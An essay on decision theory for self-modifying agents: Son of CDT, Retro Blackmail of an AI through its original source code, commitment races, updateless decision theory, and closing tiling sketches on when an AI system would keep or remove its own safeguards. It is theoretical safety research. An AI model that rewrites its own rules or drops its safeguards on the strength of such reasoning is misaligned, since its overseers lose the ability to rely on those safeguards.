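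Armstrong also uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to show when an agent can commit its later selves. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a coin has landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. On Sunday she can commit both of her later selves to a course of action. On Monday she cannot commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment.

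His principle that agents can commit their future selves does not cover selfish copies, such as the players in the twin dilemma, because each wants the gains for itself and so their preferences differ. Their ancestor still has a reason to make them cooperate, because exact copies always end up with the same payoff. Whether the ancestor cares about one descendant or both, it prefers the 2 each gets if both cooperate to the 1 each gets if both defect.

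An ancestor that cared only about the player in its original body would like another rule even better, one that made the original defect and the new copy cooperate, because the original would then get 3. But the players could follow this rule only if they knew which of them was the original, and exact copies with the same inputs cannot tell.

A programmer can also fill the ancestor's role. Soares and Fallenstein say that if an agent will face its perfect copy, its programmer should not make it follow causal decision theory. A programmer who reasons causally can agree, because the code will cause both players' choices.

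### Problems an agent is born into

Some agents never have a time 1. Meacham imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the player is born. Even if the player can bind itself from its first moment, it cannot influence what the predictor put in the boxes. A causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

Meacham uses this case to argue against the suggestion that causal reasoners do badly only when they cannot bind themselves. His player can bind itself at any time in its life but is still poorer than players who take one box.

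Copies can be in the same position. Suppose a machine builds two causal reasoners at the same moment from one blueprint and tells them about the game. Neither existed before the copying, so neither has had a chance to influence the other. The designer could have made them cooperate, but both will defect, no matter how easily they can rewrite their own code.

An agent that has existed for years can face a problem of this kind if someone has a record of its original design. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher obtains an artificial agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher has the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can commit to refusing.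 The researcher knows this and works out from the code whether the agent will do so.

An agent that would commit itself to refusing is safe, because the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. But a causal reasoner treats the researcher's prediction as an effect of its old code, which its present choice cannot change. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it is also sure that the virus is coming, so committing to refuse would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the modification that would have protected it.

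### What binding tracks

Even an early commitment is useless if it can't causally affect what the agent wants to influence. A causal reasoner therefore accepts a commitment to take one box if it can be made early enough, but refuses a commitment not to smoke in the lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Burgess for this contrast. In their version of the lesion problem, smoking is worth $1,000, survival is worth $1,000,000, and cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. These numbers resemble those for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, but a commitment not to smoke costs $1,000 and leaves the risk of cancer unchanged. Making the commitment earlier doesn't help, because the lesion affects the desire to smoke and nothing the agent decides affects the lesion.

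Yudkowsky's earlier paper describes a version in which the commitment is harmful. A gene makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses, while the gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal reasoner that committed itself to avoiding gum would therefore raise its risk of death by ten percentage points if it had the gene and by three if it did not.

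Yudkowsky offered this contrast in answer to Nozick, who had challenged one-boxers to identify a relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the lesion. Gibbard and Harper had written that the problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky argued that their structures must differ, because even a causal reasoner treats them differently when it can commit in advance.

He is right that the two problems differ, but a causal theorist can explain the difference without giving up the case for taking both boxes. In Newcomb's problem the player's disposition helps cause the prediction, whereas in the lesion problem the lesion helps cause the disposition, so only the player in Newcomb's problem can gain by changing its disposition early. When the time comes to choose, neither player's act can affect whether it gets the million or the cancer, so to a causal theorist the two choices are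 alike.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead attribute the difference to the prediction's dependence on the player's decision function, which they think gives the player a reason to take one box even without a commitment. The ordinary Newcomb's problem involves both this dependence and the commitment's causal influence on the predictor, so we cannot tell which one leads a causal reasoner to accept the commitment.

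In Meacham's case, the predictor acts before the player's birth and bases her prediction on how the player will decide, but the player cannot influence her. A causal reasoner refuses to commit itself to taking one box here because the commitment would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, just as it refuses to give up smoking. Its willingness to bind itself therefore depends only on what the commitment would cause.

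The ability to self-modify is enough to make a causal reasoner cooperate in the twin dilemma only if the modification causally precedes the copying, or if the agent thinks it likely enough that it does. Before the copying, the agent can affect both players by modifying itself, so the other player resembles Newcomb's predictor. After the copying, the other player resembles the lesion, because the agent can no longer affect it. The players are still perfectly correlated, but a causal reasoner has no reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator, even if it can.

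## What would a causal reasoner turn itself into?

A causal reasoner that expects someone to copy it can install a rule of cooperating with its copies. It may also expect to meet predictors, blackmailers and other agents it can't list in advance. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a single change that covers them all. At time t, the agent commits to doing, in any later situation, whatever it would have committed at t to do in that situation. Defenders of FDT call the resulting rule Son of CDT.

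Soares and Fallenstein reach the same rule in a different way. A causal reasoner at time t knows that its later self will judge acts by what they can still cause then. It would prefer its later self to keep judging acts by their effects as calculated at t, so it rewrites itself to do so permanently. The new agent does well in every problem like Newcomb's that begins after t, but does as badly as the original agent in those that began earlier.

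This description assumes that other parties respond only to what the agent does. If they reward something else, a causal reasoner might turn itself into almost anything. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, imagines a predictor that pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. The money might make that belief worth adopting.

### Where the boundary falls

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a wiki article, illustrates the rule with times of day. An agent starts as a causal reasoner and gains the ability to rewrite its code at 7 a.m. At 9 a.m. a predictor who has scanned it fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the scan was made at 8 a.m., the agent wants its successor to take one box, because its rewrite at 7 will help cause what the scan records. If the scan was made at 6 a.m., it wants its successor to take both boxes.

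The predictor is equally accurate either way, because it can work out from the 6 a.m. scan how the agent will rewrite itself at 7. But the agent considers only whether its choice at 7 can affect the prediction.

Son of CDT also cooperates with a copy made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made before, even though the earlier copy rewrites itself at 7 too and adopts the same rule. Suppose someone copies the agent at 6, both agents rewrite themselves at 7, and someone copies each of them at 8. If the four players know who came from whom, each cooperates with the one player that shares its 7 a.m. ancestor and defects against the other two.

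Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game shows how the rule works in a larger group. Each of twenty players chooses between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for itself. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Suppose all twenty are copies, and each shares its modified ancestor with k of the others. Son of CDT calculates that a policy of cooperating gains it 2k dollars and loses it $5, so it cooperates only if k is at least 3. If the twenty players come from ten modified ancestors with two descendants each, k is 1, and they all defect. An FDT agent would count all nineteen others and cooperate.

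These examples use clock times for convenience, but the boundary depends on what each modification can causally affect. Carlsmith imagines twins so far apart that light from one could not reach the other until both had chosen. Suppose a factory built them from one blueprint and shipped them to their distant rooms, where each rewrites itself at 7 and plays at 8. Each twin chooses an hour after the other modifies itself, but no effect of that modification can arrive in time, so both defect.

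Distance alone doesn't prevent cooperation. If an agent rewrites itself before someone copies it and sends the copy light-years away, the two will cooperate, because the modification is a cause of both choices. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a Son of CDT agent acts as if it controlled whatever is both logically correlated with its decisions and causally downstream of its creation. An FDT agent requires only the logical correlation.

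### Why later successors keep the same boundary

As time passes, an unmodified causal reasoner keeps recalculating what its choices can still affect. Arbital describes one that pays an assistant $100, before Newcomb's predictor arrives, to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes. If it unexpectedly gets the chance after the predictor has left, it will pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Son of CDT doesn't need the assistant, because it still follows the calculation it made before the predictor came.

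In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of a causal reasoner as not caring about events it can no longer affect. As time passes, it stops caring about more and more of the world. Becoming Son of CDT prevents further losses but doesn't reverse earlier ones, so the agent does worse by waiting. If it waits until 8 to rewrite itself, it will take both boxes from a predictor who scanned it at 7.30, and will probably find one of them empty.

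Arbital adds that if Son of CDT builds further agents, they will all have the same boundary. For example, an agent that became Son of CDT at 7 might be able to build a successor at noon. It would judge any change to the boundary by the calculation fixed at 7. If it moved the boundary to noon, the successor would take both boxes from a perfect predictor who had scanned Son of CDT at 10, which would cost $999,000. If it removed the boundary, the successor would take one box from a predictor with a scan from 6, which would cost $1,000. Since either change would lose money, Son of CDT keeps the boundary at 7.

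### Why it doesn't install FDT

A causal reasoner that wants money has an apparent reason to install FDT without exceptions, since FDT agents get the million whether the scan is old or new. Two readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed about whether it would do so. The first imagined two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who commit to one-boxing in case they ever meet Newcomb's predictor, then try to extend the commitment to every problem of the same kind. After much mathematics they arrive at something close to FDT, without ever doubting CDT. The second reader replied that they would arrive at Son of CDT instead. They would still take both boxes if the prediction came before their conversation, even if the predictor had foreseen how the conversation would end.

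The arithmetic supports this reply. Let m be the parent's probability that a predictor working from a 6 a.m. scan puts the million in the box. Nothing the parent does at 7 a.m. can affect m, so it uses the same m to evaluate both successors. The last column shows what each successor would actually get from a perfect predictor.

| Successor installed at 7 a.m. | Payoff if the scan is from 8 a.m. | Parent's estimate if the scan is from 6 a.m. | Actual payoff if the scan is from 6 a.m. |
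|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × m | $1,000,000 |
| Son of CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 | $1,000 |

The parent calculates that an FDT successor forgoes $1,000 whatever m is. Even a parent certain that the predictor had foreseen an FDT successor (m = 1) would rather install one that takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The parent would only choose based on the last column if it treated its choice at 7 as determining what the predictor concluded from a scan made at 6. A reasoner that did so would take one box without modifying itself.

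The objection does succeed if the parent can only remain a causal reasoner or install FDT without the exception. It then faces the same gamble as a player deciding whether to commit to one box, so it will install FDT if it thinks the chance of a later scan is above 0.1%. A parent that could include the exception might still omit it to save effort. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting a predictor with an old scan, the exception is worth only $10 to it, so it will leave the exception out if the extra programming costs more than that.

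Son of CDT and FDT recommend the same acts as long as nobody relies on information from before the modification. Both smoke in the lesion problem, and both pay the driver in Parfit's desert, provided the hitchhiker rewrote itself before the driver read its face. An agent that rewrites itself early, before anyone has scanned it, may rarely meet a problem where the two rules differ. But it can't rewrite itself before it exists, so it remains vulnerable to anyone who has its original design.

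### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem exploits this weakness. It builds on a simpler case, Counterfactual Blackmail. In both, a researcher demands $100 million to stop a virus from causing $150 million in damage. In the simpler case, the researcher studies the agent's current code. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because paying costs $50 million less than refusing. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

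Son of CDT is safe from this attack if the researcher gets its code after the modification. Its policy of refusing to pay then helps cause the researcher's decision. The researcher reads the code, sees that it won't pay, and does not release the virus.

In Retro Blackmail, where the researcher has only the original code, the attack works as follows:

1. The researcher obtains the original code, which follows CDT.
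2. The agent considers committing itself to refuse. It assigns some probability d to the release of the virus. The researcher's decision will depend on the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, so d is the same whether it commits or not.
3. The agent expects to lose $150 million × d if it commits and $100 million × d if it doesn't. It therefore declines to commit.
4. The researcher works through this reasoning in the old code, concludes that the agent will pay, and releases the virus.
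5. The agent pays $100 million.

A causal reasoner does no better by rewriting itself earlier. Son of CDT does what its parent would have committed it to do, and even a parent that rewrote itself in the first moment of its life would not commit it to refusing blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein describe the parent's reasoning as follows. A future blackmailer will study a simulated agent that starts from the original code. If the simulated agent commits to refusing, nobody will blackmail the real one, so the real one has no need to commit. If the simulated agent doesn't commit, the blackmail will come anyway, and a commitment to refuse will only make the outcome worse. The parent overlooks that the simulated agent is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion. An agent that took this into account would commit to refusing and lose nothing by it.

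The agent would also escape the blackmail if the researcher had to inspect its current code before releasing the virus. A commitment not to pay would then affect the researcher's decision, so a causal reasoner would make one. The researcher therefore does better by relying on the old code and not looking again.

The attack requires a lot of foresight, because the researcher must predict from an agent's initial code how it will develop and what it will eventually do. Even a risk-neutral blackmailer would need to be more than 60% confident of payment, since it would gain $100 million if the agent pays and lose $150 million if the agent doesn't.

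### Does the difference matter?

Some people who think about AI safety are not worried by these failures. They would run a causal reasoner and let it build its own successor. They argue that if a program affects the world only through the acts it selects, no program does better than CDT. If it also affects the world in other ways, such as when other agents read its code, a causal reasoner will notice this and replace itself with whatever program does best. That program is Son of CDT by definition, so nobody needs to specify it in advance. They add that nobody has yet fully defined an FDT agent.

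By this definition, the program "does best" only according to the parent's causal reasoning at the moment of choice. Critics of CDT reject that standard, under which the agent who pays the blackmailer has made no mistake.

Oesterheld's paper shows how much could depend on the choice of standard. Several physical theories imply that the universe is vast, or that there are many universes. If one of these theories is right, many agents elsewhere probably think about problems like this one as we do but have different goals. None of them can affect the others' choices, but Oesterheld argues that they should cooperate anyway, and calls the idea multiverse-wide superrationality.

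In his example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. It can achieve 1 more unit of its own goal, or provide 100 units of what agents elsewhere value, such as art and science. A distant agent that cares mainly about art may face the reverse choice in a world that has many interesting things but also a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help too, so both expect to gain far more than they give up.

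Son of CDT does not take part in this exchange. Oesterheld points out that a causal reasoner's commitments cover only copies based on its own future versions, and its modification has no effect on these distant agents. He allows for a weaker form of cooperation if the universe keeps dividing into branches, as the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics holds. When a branch divides after the modification, the agents in the resulting branches all descend from the modified agent, so the modification is a common cause of their choices.

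Supporters of running a causal reasoner reply that nothing anyone does can improve places beyond all causal contact, so Son of CDT loses nothing by ignoring them. Their critics think that most of the value we could bring about may lie in such places, which would make the loss enormous. This is the original dispute between causal and non-causal theories, with much larger stakes. Oesterheld's argument also applies only to agents that care about what happens in places they will never see, so it gives the selfish players in the twin dilemma no reason to help distant strangers.

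### Exploitation in bargaining

Critics also argue that agents on Earth could exploit Son of CDT. In the Ultimatum Game, a Proposer suggests how to split $10 with a Responder. If the Responder refuses, both get nothing. A causal Responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a Proposer who knows this offers $1. An FDT Responder can adopt a policy of refusing anything below $9, and a causal Proposer who knows this will offer $9. Arbital concludes that if the players know each other's code, an agent that follows a theory like FDT will get $9 against a causal reasoner, whether it is the Proposer or the Responder.

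Some defenders of FDT think Son of CDT would do no better than its parent. The parent predicts that the FDT agent will refuse less than $9 from the successor too, and it treats this refusal as a fact it can't change. It therefore builds a successor that offers $9 and keeps $1, because one that insisted on an even split would get nothing. The FDT agent can foresee this, which gives it a reason to hold out for $9.

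Opponents of this argument reply that nobody could single out the offspring of causal reasoners. If "offspring" means every agent that came into existence after a causal reasoner, it includes everyone, because some past humans were causal reasoners. If it means agents whose goals resemble those of a causal reasoner, it includes any machine with roughly human goals. If it means agents that causal reasoners or their descendants created on purpose, it probably includes any future AI system, since some of its designers or their ancestors will have reasoned causally. On any of these definitions, building an FDT agent would not avoid the exploitation. If the FDT agent treats some kinds of newcomers fairly, a causal reasoner can build a newcomer of that kind.

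A defender of the exploitation argument can answer that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm, which others could recognise without knowing who built it. But a causal reasoner that expected others to exploit that algorithm would install a different one if that would get it better treatment. Penalising an agent for who built it also looks like the kind of unfair problem that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside, in which the payoff depends on something other than what the agent would do.

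The reply about offspring answers the claim that others could exploit every descendant of a causal reasoner, but it is less convincing if the opponent has already settled its demands by studying this particular parent's old code. Such an opponent doesn't need a definition of offspring, because it only has to predict what this parent's successor will offer. The parent can't affect that prediction, so the successor loses for the same reason as in Retro Blackmail. If the opponent instead settles its demands after examining only the finished successor, the parent can build one that never offers more than $5, and the opponent will do best to accept.

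### Commitment races

If both players can bind themselves, each may try to do it first. A Proposer would like to commit to offering only $1, and a Responder to refusing anything below $9. Arbital calls such tactics "precommitment warfare" and notes that if both players use them, both get nothing.

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) argues that this danger is general. Agents that choose purely by expected consequences, without regard to how their options arose, have a motive to commit themselves as soon as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous. Kokotajlo presented these as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though a later note said they had stood the test of time.

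A causal reasoner has another reason to modify itself early, because Son of CDT ignores every correlation that arose before the modification. But an agent that commits itself in its first minutes knows little about the agents it will meet. Suppose two causal reasoners each build a successor that always demands 60% of some resource, and neither learns of the other's commitment until it has made its own. Their successors can never agree on a division. An agent that commits to cooperating with its future copies doesn't run this risk, because the copies inherit the same commitment.

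FDT agents have this problem too. According to Arbital, nobody has derived from first principles how two of them should divide the $10. Under one informal proposal, the Responder accepts unfair offers just rarely enough that the Proposer gains nothing by making them. If the Responder considers $5 fair, it accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the Proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split. Two agents whose ideas of fairness differ by a few cents would still reach a deal nearly every time.

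## Do agents that follow other theories ever need to bind themselves?

A causal reasoner has to bind itself early because, once someone has copied it, it can affect only one of the two players. But evidential and functional reasoners expect 2 from cooperating in the twin dilemma and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate without changing anything about themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

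An evidential reasoner doesn't need to bind itself as long as the two copies have the same information. Once they learn different things, it too may do better if it has bound itself beforehand. A functional reasoner's choice in that case depends on a detail of how its theory is stated.

### Binding as evidence

Suppose the copying is over, and a technician will replace both players' decision rules with CDT before the game starts. Each player can prevent this by buying a lock that fixes its own move as cooperation. A causal reasoner wouldn't take the lock even for free, just as it wouldn't rewrite itself to cooperate at this stage. An evidential reasoner knows that its copy is considering the same offer and will make the same choice. It expects 2 minus the price if it buys the lock and 1 if it doesn't, so it will pay any price below 1.

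Without the technician's threat, both evidential reasoners would cooperate anyway, so neither would pay for a lock. Unlike the causal reasoner, they don't have to bind themselves before the copying, because binding oneself afterward is just as good evidence about the copy as cooperating is.

This works only if the agent's decision to bind itself is evidence about the other player. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a case where it is not. Alice and Bob each build a successor, and the successors play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build a successor that always defects, or one that does whatever looks best by her original beliefs, without updating them. If both players built the second kind, their successors would almost certainly act alike, and both would cooperate. But Alice, who follows EDT, thinks that her choice of successor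 tells her nothing about Bob's, and that there is a 50% chance he will build the cooperative kind. She therefore expects $5 from Bob's successor whichever kind she builds. She would keep all $5 with a defector but only $4 with a cooperative successor, which would pay $1, so she builds the defector.

If Alice and Bob were exact copies with the same information, each would expect the other to build the same kind of successor. They would build cooperators, because two cooperators would earn them $9 each and two defectors would earn them nothing.

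Finnveden concludes that an evidential reasoner would install in itself a rule, "son-of-EDT", meant to benefit the agents the reasoner was correlated with when it made the change. The rule gives little weight to later correlations. It resembles Son of CDT, except that which agents it is meant to benefit depends on what the modification was evidence for rather than what it could cause. Finnveden's argument doesn't cover cases where agents predict each other.

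### The payer and the receiver

Two agents remain copies only while they observe the same things. Suppose that, after the copying, a fair coin makes one of them the payer and the other the receiver, and each learns its role. The payer can then give up 1 unit so that the receiver gains 3, while the receiver has nothing to decide. As in the twin dilemma, each agent cares only about its own payoff.

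Before the roles are known, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = +1 to each copy, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Both copies would therefore like the payer to pay, whichever copy that is. But once the payer knows its role, a causal reasoner refuses because paying causes it to lose 1 and brings it nothing. An evidential reasoner also refuses, because the other copy has no choice to make, so paying isn't evidence of anything that would benefit the payer.

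Either reasoner would pay if it had bound itself in time. Before the copying, both can see that a commitment to pay will pass to both copies and is worth +1. Between the copying and the coin toss, they disagree:

- A causal reasoner holds fixed the probability p that the other copy would pay. It expects 3p/2 − ½ if it commits itself and 3p/2 if it doesn't, so it declines.
- An evidential reasoner expects its copy to do as it does. It gets +1 if both commit themselves and 0 if neither does, so it accepts, and would give up anything less than 1 to be able to.

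An updateless reasoner pays without having bound itself, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned its role, even though it now knows it has the losing one.

| Theory | No chance to bind | Can bind only between the copying and the toss | Can bind before the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | refuses | refuses | pays |
| EDT | refuses | pays | pays |
| FDT, conditioning on its role | refuses | pays | pays |
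| FDT, not conditioning on its role | pays | pays | pays |
| UDT | pays | pays | pays |

FDT has two rows because its short definition, choosing the best output of one's decision function, doesn't specify whether the agent first takes its role as given. If it does, then it only loses 1 by changing its output from "refuse" to "pay". But in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent doesn't condition its beliefs on being the payer. It uses that observation only to identify which output to vary, namely its function's output on the input "you are the payer". If that output is "pay", the agent loses 1 in the half of cases where it is the payer and gains 3 in the half where its copy is, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts, and an agent following that version also pays.

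Some discussions of FDT are about the other version. A reader of DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* calls it "timeslice FDT" and suggests that it would take one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem but both when the boxes are transparent. DiGiovanni advises an agent to bind its later self if it can, but points out that merely intending to pay doesn't do this.

Staying ignorant can serve the same purpose as binding oneself. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidential reasoner facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because it would take both boxes if it saw the million, and so the predictor probably wouldn't put the million there. Suppose each copy in the payer's game could give the instruction "if I am the payer, pay" before learning its role. An evidential reasoner would give this instruction, and would pay up to 1 unit to stay ignorant until it had done so. A causal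 reasoner wouldn't give it even while ignorant of its role, because it expects to lose half a unit by doing so.

The twin dilemma has the same problem if the players move in turn. Suppose a coin decides which copy moves first, and the other sees that move before choosing. An evidential reasoner that sees its copy cooperate will defect, because its choice is no longer evidence about the copy's move and defecting gets it 3 instead of 2. The first player foresees this and defects, so each gets 1. If both had committed before the toss to cooperate when moving first and to cooperate in return when moving second, each would have received 2.

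### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the payment benefits nobody. Omega, an honest and perfectly accurate predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent had never heard of the game before the toss, and it won't meet Omega again.

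Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov notes that an agent with advance notice could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. A causal reasoner would sign, because the contract would affect Omega's prediction. Here the agent hears of the game too late to sign one. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential reasoners refuse to pay, while updateless reasoners pay.

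Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the theory that people later named updateless decision theory. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. It chooses as follows:

1. It regards the world as a program that runs S, perhaps in several places. The program may also contain other algorithms that always give the same output as S. Since the agent doesn't know exactly which program describes its world, it considers a list of candidates.
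2. For each possible output, it estimates how these programs would run if S returned that output on input X.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

Dai applied this to a version of counterfactual mugging in which heads and tails are swapped and the agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the world program runs S on the input "heads" to see whether it pays. If the coin lands tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would output on "heads". An agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. The agent therefore pays if it thinks Omega's prediction depends closely enough on its output.

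Dai's algorithm has no explicit step for updating probabilities, so the agent never discards the tails branch, even though its input shows that the coin landed heads. The agent can ignore any program that never runs S on the current input and doesn't otherwise depend on S's output for that input, because such a program affects every option equally.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the right colour. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to the proportion of red balls left in the urn, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An ordinary reasoner that updates its beliefs would give the same answers.

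Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show that in their version of the mugging, an updateless agent should act on evidence exactly when Omega takes that evidence into account. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may give $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some trial tosses first. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if heads has a probability below 10/11. If the payment depends instead on how often the agent would pay across all the trial results it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay.

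### Who gets the benefit

The decision theorist Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning by who benefits. In "all-upside" cases, the agent that makes the choice is better off. Suppose an agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted. If it uses the answer, it will take both boxes, and a predictor that understands this will leave the opaque box empty. The agent does better to decide as though it had never done the calculation, because it will then take only the opaque box and get the million dollars itself.

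In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes are real. Whether paying has a higher expected value than refusing depends entirely on the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigned before its observations. With Nesov's stakes, an agent would refuse if its prior put the chance of tails above about 99%. Demski thinks an agent may need a different mechanism for each kind of case, because it is easier to guarantee good results when the chooser benefits.

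The payer's choice is also mixed-upside, but here the receiver is real. Armstrong stresses that agents' decisions depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other. If the payer valued both copies' payoffs equally, it would pay under any of these theories, since it would lose 1 and the other copy would gain 3. This altruism can't justify paying Omega, because nobody receives the $10,000.

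Both cases change if everyone is asked to pay. If both copies were payers at once and both paid, each would lose 1 and gain 3, for a net gain of 2. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and evidential reasoners would pay without binding themselves. Likewise, suppose Omega asked for $100 however the coin landed, and then gave $10,000 to an agent that would also have paid on the other result. An agent with a policy of paying would gain $9,900 either way.

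### Reflective consistency

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one. An agent that follows a reflectively consistent theory has no reason to replace it. CDT is reflectively inconsistent because an agent that uses it and expects to face Newcomb's problem would prefer that its future self take one box.

EDT fails it too, as the payer example shows. Yudkowsky's own example against EDT is Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The chocolate soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda creates one for vanilla. Subjects who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1 million, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

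When choosing between the ice creams, an evidential reasoner expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla, so it eats chocolate. Before drinking the soda, it would rather commit to vanilla. A commitment made then is no evidence about which soda it will get, so vanilla is worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. The reasoner binds itself here before its choice becomes evidence about the soda, whereas in the payer example it does so while its choice is still evidence about its copy.

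Any theory would fail the test if unfair problems counted, such as the one that rewards agents for choosing alphabetically. Yudkowsky therefore considers only problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. An agent can also pass the test trivially if it values its way of thinking more than any reward for changing it.

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) as a better theory. It was a forerunner of FDT and also treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation. A timeless reasoner takes one box, cooperates with its copy and chews the protective gum in the throat-abscess case. He claimed that on a large class of problems, causal and evidential reasoners would choose to imitate a timeless reasoner rather than stay as they are, if they had the choice.

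The claim compares only two options. Yudkowsky allows that a causal reasoner might prefer some third algorithm, and a causal reasoner that can install any rule does prefer Son of CDT. Finnveden's argument has a similar consequence for evidential reasoners, since Alice turned down an updateless successor even though it would have cooperated with its counterpart.

TDT may not pass the test either. According to the LessWrong Wiki, TDT's answer to counterfactual mugging seems undefined, though Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game is repeated. If a TDT agent took the result of the toss as settled, it would refuse to pay. But before the toss it would have wanted to be bound to pay, so it would be reflectively inconsistent. UDT avoids this by recommending the same policy before and after the toss.

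### Proofs that updateless agents keep their rule

Demski and colleagues wanted to know when an AI system would have no motive to remove its own safeguards. They say that an agent's properties "tile", like tiles repeated across a floor, if the agent is not motivated to change them over time. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

In their model, a policy assigns an act to each observation, and some acts modify the agent by fixing what it will do after other observations. Every policy that includes such acts has an equivalent that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. For example, instead of rewriting itself to pay and then paying, an agent could pretend to rewrite itself and pay anyway.

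Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its equivalent without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might still do so out of indifference. In the payer example, an updateless agent already pays, so it gains nothing by installing a rule that makes it pay.

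This result doesn't show that UDT is the right theory, because the agent judges every policy by its own prior. Son of CDT also has no reason to change its rule, even though it takes both boxes if the predictor scanned its parent before the modification.

Demski and colleagues think the theorem is too easy because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They therefore turn to Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time and can have a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again after being told that this is the second try. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to choosing red on the other try, red is worth $5 × r and green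 $10 × (1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. If the two tries looked identical, it would press green both times, because one output would determine both choices. Two copies with different labels could fail in the same way, and Dai introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 to prevent this.

For UDT 1.0, the main theorem shows that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act if the following conditions hold:

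- Each such act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further self-modifications.
- Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as acting the same way outwardly and knowing that the agent would give that response anyway.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together, so it won't end up in a trap like the one with the buttons.
- It knows that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
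- It expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can now identify.

Demski and colleagues admit that the last condition is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification severe, though they expect later work can weaken these limits.

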